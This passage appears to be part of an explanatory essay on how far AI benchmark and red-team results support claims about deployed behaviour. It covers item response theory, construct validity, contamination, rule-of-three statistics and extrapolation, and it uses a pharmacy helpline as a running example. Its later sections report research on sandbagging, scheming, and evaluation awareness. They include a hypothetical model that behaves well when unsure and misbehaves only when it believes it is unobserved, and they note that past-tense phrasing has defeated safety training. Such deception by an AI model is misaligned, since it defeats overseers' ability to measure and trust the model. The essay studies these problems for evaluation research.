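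Item response theory goes beyond average scores by estimating a difficulty $b$ for each question as well as an ability $\theta$ for each AI model. But most AI research infers a question's difficulty only from how many AI models get it wrong, which Voudouris and colleagues call circular. The estimate doesn't explain what makes the question hard, so researchers can't use it to write another equally hard question.

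They also object that the estimates shift when researchers add or remove AI models, although one AI model's capability can't depend on which others took the test. The objection matters mainly when the formula fits the data badly, for instance because one AI model does poorly on long calculations and another on wordy questions. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of success depends only on $\theta - b$, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. If the formula fits well, adding or removing AI models may move the zero point of the scale but should leave the gaps between the other AI models roughly as they were.

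Voudouris and colleagues accept that item response theory works when researchers combine it with a theory of what makes tasks hard. One extension they mention, the linear logistic test model, builds difficulty out of known features. For the arithmetic test, it could take the form

$$b = w_1 s + w_2 d + w_3 c$$

with $s$ for the number of steps, $d$ for digits and $c$ for carries. Researchers would still estimate the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ from test results, but they could then predict the difficulty of a problem that no AI model had attempted.

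### When a plain average is enough

A user may not care why an AI model fails, as long as the failures are rare enough. Let $q(\pi)$ be the share of the user's tasks that have features $\pi$. The share of tasks the user should expect the AI model to get right is

$$\sum_{\pi} q(\pi)\, p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

A benchmark average estimates an AI model's expected score on the benchmark's mix of tasks. It also estimates the model's expected score on a user's tasks if those tasks are like a random sample from that mix and the user runs the model in the same way. With 12,500 problems, the margin of error from sampling would be less than one percentage point.

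A benchmark's average score can mislead badly when its mix of problems differs from the user's. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are short and half are long. One AI model solves 95% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, and another solves 62.5% of each, so both score 62.5% overall. But a user with nine long problems for every short one should expect the first model to solve 36.5% of them and the second to solve 62.5%. The user could have calculated this if the evaluators had published separate scores for short and long problems.

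Voudouris and colleagues concede that an average over a representative sample estimates the share of right answers on similar samples, but say it "tells us nothing" about problems with different properties. That is slightly overstated. If the average on this benchmark were 99%, the AI model would have solved at least 98% of the long problems. An average near 50% would be consistent with a much wider range of results on those problems.

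An average score gives less support to a more ambitious claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes criteria, such as arithmetic accuracy, which people can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that an AI model can serve as a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent. According to the guide, companies often use criterion scores to make claims about constructs, for example by citing GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about reasoning.

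### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. For example, a maths test written in difficult English has poor construct validity as a measure of maths ability, because some people will fail it for lack of English.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" covers. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer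 than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The reviewers had to make judgement calls, and two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Still, its examples show how a benchmark can test less than its name suggests. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that success on these questions wouldn't predict success with larger numbers, which language models handle less well.

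Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Solving one requires understanding the story, working out which operations to use, and doing the arithmetic, and an AI model could fail at any of these stages. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank AI models more similarly than two that measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and made this comparison for the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings.

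Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, frequently gave rankings with little or no correlation. A pharmacy chain looking for the safest chatbot could therefore get a different answer depending on which refusal benchmark it consulted. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But a buyer can't assume that a single bias score covers all those tendencies.

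Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. This may be because some AI models are better at most things, which they did not adjust for. Either way, a high score on a reasoning benchmark isn't much evidence of a distinct ability to reason.

Format also predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. A shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI model, was about twice as strong a predictor as whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing.

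The clearest individual case is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. An AI model might pick John because of a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release an AI model. As AI models get better at reasoning, their BBQ scores would probably rise even if they were no less biased in other ways.

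### Why a success and a failure count differently

If an AI model writes a working attack on a piece of software, and evaluators have ruled out cheating and memorised answers, then the model can do so under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to bring it out.

A success can be much stronger evidence for an ability than a failure is against it. Suppose an AI model with the ability would succeed on 30% of attempts, and one without it would succeed by luck on 0.1%. A single success then has a likelihood ratio of $0.3/0.001 = 300$ in favour of the ability. A single failure has a ratio of only $0.999/0.7$, or about 1.4, against it.

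More failures would help if they were independent, and twenty would have a combined ratio of over 1,000. But a broken tool or an unsuitable prompt can spoil every attempt, as the muon trigger would have done in the search for neutral currents. If there is a 50% chance that such a problem would make even a capable AI model fail every time, the ratio can never exceed 2, however many attempts the evaluators make.

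Whether a success or a failure is stronger evidence about a capability depends on how easily luck could produce a success. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing works 25% of the time. Suppose an AI model with the relevant knowledge would answer correctly 90% of the time. A right answer is then 3.6 times as likely from a model that has the knowledge as from one that is guessing, and a wrong answer is 7.5 times as likely from the one that is guessing. The failure is therefore the stronger evidence here, provided the AI model was trying.

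A success is also evidence only about the conditions in which it occurred. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It could produce a correct proof by luck, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. For most purposes, evaluators need to see an AI model succeed repeatedly, though even rare success may matter if the act is very dangerous.

Refusals are a common reason for misleading failures. If an AI model succeeds only when it tries, then

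$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{tries})$$

A 20% success rate could come from an AI model that always tries and usually fails, or from one that tries a quarter of the time and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The second model is much more dangerous if somebody finds a way to stop it refusing. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly makes a model try less often, without changing how often it succeeds when it does try.

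One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an AI model further on examples of the task. If a small amount of fine-tuning produces good performance, the model probably had the ability already. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power this takes could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. However, a lot of fine-tuning may teach the model something new.

An AI model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which the threat of restrictions lowered AI models' scores, and sandbagging is the most natural reading of that result. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, an incentive affected scores that were supposed to vary only with task demands.

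Harding and Sharadin's test for trying could easily miss an AI model that can do a task but deliberately gets it wrong. Suppose a model works out the right sum and then adds one. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, so it passes both parts of the test. The evaluators would conclude that it was trying to add and couldn't. In this simple case, they would soon notice that "adding and then adding one" explains the answers better. They would have much more trouble with a model that solved easy problems correctly and deliberately made plausible mistakes on hard ones, because a model that couldn't solve the hard ones would give similar answers.

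Evaluators can look for sandbagging by changing the incentives while keeping the tasks the same. If the score rises when they remove the threat of restrictions, the lower score understated what the model can do. If it stays the same, they have learned less, since the model may be underperforming in both cases.

### Right answers from memory

The main cause of misleading successes is contamination of the training data with test questions. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when developers act in good faith, because language models learn from huge amounts of text that may include published benchmarks. Developers can also fit a model to a popular benchmark without training it on the questions, by keeping whichever techniques raise the score. Those techniques may improve scores on that benchmark more than they improve the ability it is meant to measure.

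A simple calculation shows how much contamination can matter. Suppose an AI model has memorised a fraction $m$ of the questions, always gets those right, and succeeds on a fraction $r$ of the rest. Its score is

$$m + (1 - m)\,r$$

If a model scores 80% on a test and has memorised the answers to half of the questions, it gets only 60% of the others right. A user with new questions should expect roughly that accuracy. But outsiders rarely know what share of the questions a model has memorised, because companies keep their training data private.

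Researchers can test for memorisation by giving an AI model part of a benchmark entry and seeing whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had memorised much of a dataset used to test causal reasoning. Researchers can also test a model on new questions of the same kind. AI models did significantly worse on new questions written to match GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a sign of contamination.

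An AI model can also get right answers by using a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin describe a study that traced much of this success to a few simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion if it shares enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the pilot thanked the nurse" follows from "the nurse thanked the pilot". When the researchers wrote questions on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

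Memorised answers can still be useful. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could do a good job for an auctioneer who only handles vases Kevin has seen before. Similarly, a chatbot that had memorised correct answers to a fixed list of questions would work well on a helpline where customers chose from that list, but would be a bad choice for one where they could ask anything.

### Behaviour or mechanism?

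Philosophers and scientists disagree about what good performance shows. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write that some people credit language models with human-like abilities, while others attribute the same results to shallow pattern matching. Researchers might make progress by examining a model's internal computations as well as its answers.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a proposal from 2026, sets out how to weigh the two kinds of evidence. Let $H$ be a hypothesis about how an AI model does a task, $E$ the evidence, and $a$ any other factor that affects performance, such as the format of the prompt. One way to write the rule is

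$$P(H \mid E) \propto P(H) \sum_a P(E \mid H, a)\,P(a \mid H)$$

The first term on the right is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. The sum is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, averaged over the other factors.

According to the proposal, behaviour is good evidence about people because we already know a lot about them. Decades of research have narrowed down how people might do a task, and psychologists understand how attention, motivation and memory affect the results. We know much less about language models. More explanations are plausible to begin with, and the effects of factors such as prompt format are poorly understood, so a score may fit several explanations. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares language models' choices with patterns from human psychology, also cautions that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

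Suppose an AI model adds either by a general method or by relying on remembered sums and rules of thumb. Both hypotheses predict a high score on ordinary sums, so the likelihood ratio for such a score is close to 1. Now suppose researchers find internal activity that seems to represent the carried digit, alter it, and see the answer change as it would if the model used the general method. If this result has a probability of 70% under the first hypothesis and 5% under the second, its likelihood ratio is 14.

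This depends on the experiment being reliable. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which map an AI model's internal activity onto everyday psychological concepts are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in demanding tests of behaviour. If an AI model that relied on remembered sums would produce the same result in the carried-digit experiment half the time, the ratio would fall from 14 to 1.4.

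Well-chosen behavioural tests can also do better than the proposal suggests. An AI model that relies on remembered sums should do badly on twelve-digit numbers, so success on those would be strong evidence for a general method. The same strategy exposed BERT's shortcuts. A user who only wants to know how often the model will be right may not need to know its method. Voudouris and colleagues make the related point that engineers could measure how much force breaks a glass without knowing why glass breaks.

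Evidence from inside an AI model would be most valuable where two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour afterwards, as with skilful sandbagging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes showing that a model's internal activity contains some information from showing that the model uses it. Evidence of use is still scarce even for plain language models, and for AI agents both kinds of evidence are mostly missing.

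## What a test result says about behaviour after release

Suppose the developer's grading was faultless and its AI model really does tend to refuse harmful requests like those in the test. The pharmacy chain still needs four premises to get from that result to its own helpline:

- The system is the same. The product contains the tested version of the AI model, with the same filters, instructions and tools.
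- The inputs and users are similar. Customers ask for roughly the same kinds of thing as the test prompts, in roughly the same ways.
- There were enough trials to turn up failures at the rate the chain cares about.
- The test didn't change the behaviour. The AI model would have acted the same way if nobody had been testing it.

The chain can check the first premise by comparing versions and settings, although the developer may update the product later. The other three are harder to check.

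Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions that partly overlap with these. Statistical sufficiency means having enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent actual use. Structural generalisation means that good behaviour extends beyond the test prompts, so that a pass reflects a general property of the AI model rather than practice at passing. Kaur doesn't list sameness of the system as a condition, but notes that a failure rate always depends on both the AI model and how testers try to draw out harmful replies, sample and score.

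### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of requests and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

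The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the 1,000 clean trials, it gives the 0.3% limit mentioned earlier, which would allow 30,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

The 0.3% limit means that a system with a higher failure rate would have completed the test without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. It also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance would depend on how plausible different rates were before the test.

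Kaur applied this reasoning to eight widely used sets of test prompts. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so a clean result gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. The largest of the eight has 2,100 items, which gives a limit of 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often an AI model with a given failure rate would get a clean result by luck. A model that fails once in 100 prompts has about a 0.5% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 59% chance.

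Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The audit covers only the benchmarks' size, and its failure rates are assumptions. One of the eight benchmarks tests whether AI models refuse harmless requests, so it wouldn't support a claim about harm however large it was.

Comparing two AI models' failure rates takes even more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, benchmarks of these sizes have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require nearly 3,700 prompts for each model.

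The likelihood ratio for a clean result also depends heavily on how rare failures are. If one hypothesis is that the failure rate is $p$ and the other is that it is half of that, 520 clean trials favour the lower rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^{520}$$

This is about 14 if $p$ is 1%, but only 1.3 if $p$ is 0.1%. Kaur infers that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure when failures are common. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is less striking than it sounds, because at $p = 1\%$ a single failure would also favour the lower rate. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate should fail two or three times.

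All of these calculations assume independent trials. People often write benchmark prompts in families, by filling in the same template or rewording the same request, and a system that passes one prompt will probably pass its relatives. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth about 526 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to roughly 0.57%.

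Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude 2 had given a reply worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were worse than a refusal. Users receive individual replies, and Kaur points out that nobody can work out the failure rate per reply from the published figures.

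### When the prompts aren't like the requests

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur uses an extreme case to show that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate after release unless something links the test to actual use. In this case, the system always fails on one type of request, which testers almost never include and customers almost always make. The system can therefore get a clean result and then fail nearly every customer.

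A milder case is already bad enough. Suppose 95% of the helpline's requests are like the test prompts, and the other 5% are of kinds that nobody tested. After 1,000 clean trials, the most that the chain can conclude is that the overall failure rate is below

$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 5.3\%$$

An upper limit of more than 5% on the failure rate would allow more than 500,000 failures in ten million uses. Running another million prompts of the same kinds would only lower that limit to about 5%.

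A test can also include too few requests of some kinds. Phrasing requests in the past tense, for example, has defeated safety training before. If only ten of the 1,000 prompts are in the past tense and the model passes all ten, its failure rate on past-tense requests could still be as high as 26%.

Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to see how far benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by shared words and by a language model's representation of meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

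Most users aren't trying to get a poison recipe, so a benchmark of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic. It may still resemble the requests of people who do want one, but Kaur says nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to check this against. For the pharmacy chain, the difference from ordinary traffic is a problem even if the benchmarks represent attackers perfectly, because most of its customers will ask ordinary questions about medicines.

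### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

Public officials face the same inference when they want to know whether a programme that succeeded in one place will succeed in another. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, distinguishes three claims that researchers often confuse: "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". A well-run trial can establish the first, but officials need evidence for the third.

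Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined extra food with health measures and advice for pregnant women. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. The World Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas the project covered as in those it didn't, even though children's carers in the project areas had learned more about nutrition.

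One reason seems to be that many families in Bangladesh replaced a child's usual meals with the extra food and gave those meals to someone else in the household. Cartwright's *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance* argues that a principle can hold in one place and fail in another because it is too concrete. "Better nutritional knowledge plus supplementary feeding improves children's nutrition" was true in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. "Better knowledge plus enough resources to use it" is more likely to be true in both, because the feeding programme supplied those resources only in Tamil Nadu.

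Cartwright uses a simple equation to show why a trial result may not carry over:

$$Y = a + bX + W$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the policy, $W$ stands for other causes, and $b$ sums up all the supporting factors the policy needs to work. A randomised trial measures the average of $b$ among its participants, multiplied by the change in $X$. If the supporting factors are less common elsewhere, the policy will have less effect there. Introducing a policy can also change the supporting factors. When California cut class sizes, it needed twice as many teachers within a year and couldn't find enough trained ones. The fall in teaching quality cancelled out the benefit.

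Cartwright argues that a result from one setting is relevant to another only if the correct explanations of what happens in the two settings have something in common, and only if the rest of the explanation holds in the new setting. She says we need evidence of this relevance before we can use the result as evidence. Seeing many white swans helps to predict the colour of a bird on the river if the bird is a swan, but not if it's a duck.

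For the helpline, the common element might be that the AI model refuses requests it recognises as harmful. The supporting factor is that harmful requests look harmful. This is true of a request for a poison recipe, but a question about taking two medicines together looks harmless even when the combination is dangerous. The 1,000 refusals could therefore be excellent evidence of a general tendency and still be almost irrelevant to the helpline's main risk.

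Cartwright adds that people should be no more confident that a result is relevant than they are that the other necessary factors are present. If the chain thinks there is a 60% chance that its customers' dangerous questions will look dangerous, it should be at most 60% confident that the score is relevant.

The evidence that something is evidence may itself need support, so the need for support could go on forever, as with Boyd's metadata. Cartwright accepts this and says people have to stop somewhere reasonable.

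She also doubts that different places usually share the same causal structure. She notes that even three toasters on sale in Oxford probably work differently inside. The pharmacy chain is in a better position than the World Bank was, because a developer can put an exact copy of the tested AI model into the product. The differences are mostly in the instructions, tools, filters and people around the model.

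### The extrapolator's circle

To trust the score, the chain has to show that the test resembles the helpline in the ways that matter. But finding out which ways matter seems to require knowing how the system behaves on the helpline, and if the chain knew that, it wouldn't need the test. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

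Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* using Steel's example of aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice, and a trial on people would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared stages of the process by which aflatoxins cause cancer across species. Mice were very good at making aflatoxins harmless during the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans were not. Aflatoxins also produced a characteristic mutation in rats, which researchers found in human cells in the laboratory too. They concluded that rats were the better guide to the effects on people.

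This avoids the circle because researchers don't need to know the whole process in humans. They look for stages at which the species are likely to differ, preferably late ones that any effect has to pass through.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that policymakers often can't use this remedy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed liver cancer, so the question was whether the food had caused the cancer. Officials considering a new policy want to predict effects that haven't happened yet, so they have no late stages to examine. The pharmacy chain is in the same position before its helpline opens.

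Khosrowi also examines the statistical remedy of adjusting a result for known differences between two places. If smaller classes help more when teachers are better, for example, a researcher can reduce the expected benefit for a district with worse teachers. This assumes that the intervention works in the same way in both places. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help. Reweighting a benchmark average to match a user's mix of tasks similarly assumes that the AI model's success rate on each kind of task will be the same in use as in the test.

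The pharmacy chain can still partly avoid this circularity, because it can learn what customers ask without knowing how the new system will answer. It could run the AI model on questions from its existing telephone service. OpenAI's deployment simulation applies a similar idea to past conversations with chatbots. The telephone questions wouldn't perfectly match those the new system would receive, since people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a pharmacist, and each answer affects the next question.

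### What a pass or a fail is worth

Suppose the chain thinks there is a 20% chance that a system would be unsafe in use. It has a test that a safe system passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.06}{0.82} \approx 7\%$$

If it fails, the chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.14}{0.18} \approx 78\%$$

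Failing the test changes the odds that a system is safe much more than passing does. An unsafe system is 14 times as likely to fail as a safe one, while a safe system is only about three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one.

Now suppose that an unsafe AI model recognises the test and behaves well during it, so that it also passes 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the probability at 20%, because safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass. A fail also leaves it at 20%, because both kinds of model fail 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to safety.

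A test result is therefore informative only to the extent that the two pass rates differ. Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe AI models and 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of safety. If the attacks instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio is only 1.5, so a high success rate alone is little guide to how informative the attacks are.

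Developers could estimate how often unsafe models pass a test by running it on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The estimate would be too low if the model under evaluation recognised the test and the known unsafe model didn't.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without using prior probabilities. She argues that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. In the example, an unsafe system would fail 70% of the time, so the evaluation is a moderately severe test of the claim that the system is safe. If unsafe systems recognise the test, they fail only 5% of the time, and a pass is almost no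 evidence of safety.

Severity depends on the exact claim as well as the test. If a system's failure rate is 0.3% or higher, 1,000 independent trials have at least a 95% chance of revealing a failure. A result with no failures is therefore a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 0.3%. It is a much weaker test of the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the same trials have only a 63% chance of revealing a failure.

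Mayo's approach has the advantage that nobody has to invent a figure such as 20%. But the chain needs to know more than the severity to decide whether to buy. If it had good reason to think that 90% of such systems were unsafe, a system that passed the same test would still have a 74% chance of being unsafe.

### How often AI models notice a test

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. Traditional alignment evaluations test whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in these evaluations as in real conversations. In tests that imitated real use, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real conversations.

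More realistic tests can apparently bring the rate at which a model mentions being tested down to normal. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick an AI model into breaking its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. That isn't necessarily a sign that it recognised a test, because real users attempt jailbreaks too.

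Some tests may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models. An AI model that knew this could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it was being tested.

An AI model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined its AI models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of cases in a test for destructive behaviour in coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

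Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared AI models' internal activity with what the models say. They gave six openly available models 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair began "You are talking to a real user" and the other began "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to build a probe, a formula that scores how much a new prompt looks like a test to the model. They then tried the probe on real conversations and on questions from an honesty test.

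For every AI model, the best version of the probe ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet in at least 93.9% of their answers to the honesty test, the AI models gave no sign of knowing it was a test, and the probe's scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that an AI model hasn't noticed a test just because its answers don't mention one.

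But the probe may detect something simpler than awareness, since benchmark questions have a recognisable style. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open AI models to say whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. Given a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the best model ranked them correctly 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people in earlier research. On prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, the best score fell to 62%. One model dropped from 68% to 51%, no better than guessing, so it had apparently learned what benchmark questions look like.

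These AI models were fairly small, and larger ones did slightly better, so the results may understate what the most advanced models can do. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark question, its score will be misleading whether the model is aware of being tested or only responding to the style of the prompt.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

A test result is weaker evidence if the AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The clearest evidence that this may happen comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They trained AI models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Covert behaviour became less common in tests, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so the improvement might have come partly from recognising the tests.

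According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers directly suppressed the AI models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. This shows that awareness of being tested affected the measured behaviour. It doesn't show how often the models would act covertly in real use, because a test with that awareness suppressed still differs from real use in other ways.

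A simpler experiment had a similar result. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far AI models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers began each prompt by saying it was part of a behavioural evaluation, almost all the models mentioned evaluation more often and became much less biased. The researchers infer that unspoken awareness of being tested probably didn't explain the original results, since the announcement would then have made no difference. That seems right if the announcement only informed the models of the test, but it may also have prompted them to be careful, just as a speed camera sign can prompt drivers who already know about the camera to slow down.

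Awareness of being tested doesn't always make AI models look safer. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 AI models harmful requests and had another AI model judge the replies. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told instead that the situation was real. The abstract warns that scores under test conditions overstate safety, but this comparison slightly favours the opposite conclusion.

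In another experiment, the same researchers found that an AI model outright refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and clear compliance hardly changed. An AI model might reasonably be less strict when a request seems unable to hurt anyone, so a test that looks hypothetical could make a fairly safe system look worse than it is.

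Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between behaviour under test and behaviour in use the evaluation differential. If $P_T$ is how often something happens in test-like conditions and $P_D$ is how often it happens in conditions like those of real use, then

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

In their invented example, an AI model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate after release is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then $ED = -0.20$ and the rate after release is $0.05 + 0.20 = 25\%$. The developer's claim is then false, even though the test result seems to support it.

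They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. One AI model might always behave well in test-like conditions and never in use-like ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. On an equal mixture, each scores 50%. A developer would have to report the two conditions separately to show the difference. Most benchmarks don't include use-like conditions, so their scores contain no information about the differential.

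This weakens some claims more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that if an AI model does something in a test, we can still claim that it can do it under those conditions. A claim about how often it does so in use becomes weaker. A claim that the rate in use is below some limit may be false, especially for behaviour the model has reason to hide, such as deception.

### Does awareness make every behavioural test worthless?

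Heidari and colleagues mention an outside organisation that declined to assess whether an advanced AI model was misaligned, because the model said so often that it was being tested that the organisation considered its own results unreliable. Concluding that all behavioural tests of AI models are worthless would be a much larger step.

In the example with the 20% prior, a result became worthless only because every unsafe AI model recognised the test and behaved well enough to match a safe one. If only some do, the result is weaker but still counts:

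| Share of unsafe AI models that recognise the test and behave well | Chance of being unsafe after a pass | Chance of being unsafe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 78% |
| 10% | 9% | 76% |
| 50% | 14% | 65% |
| 90% | 19% | 37% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

When 90% of unsafe AI models behave well under test, a pass barely changes the chain's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe, but a fail still nearly doubles it.

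Longer tests can't fully make up for this. If a fraction $a$ of unsafe AI models behave well throughout any test, the likelihood ratio for a pass can't exceed $1/a$. If $a$ is 10%, the ratio is at most 10, which would reduce the 20% to about 2.4%. The rule of three has no such ceiling because it assumes that behaviour is the same in trials as in use.

In most published results, AI models recognise well under 100% of tests, but a model that wanted to deceive its evaluators wouldn't have to recognise every one. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and misbehave only when it was confident that it wasn't being tested. To catch it, evaluators would need tests that convinced it the situation was real. However, such a model would also behave well in much of its actual use, because it would often be unsure there too. The danger would lie in the situations it could most easily tell apart from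 a test, which might include the ones with the highest stakes.

Deliberate good behaviour under test can hide only some kinds of failure. A chatbot that doesn't know that two medicines interact can't hide its ignorance by recognising the test, though it might check its answer more carefully, which would make the score somewhat too high. For mistakes like this, unrepresentative prompts are probably a bigger problem for the pharmacy chain than evaluation awareness.

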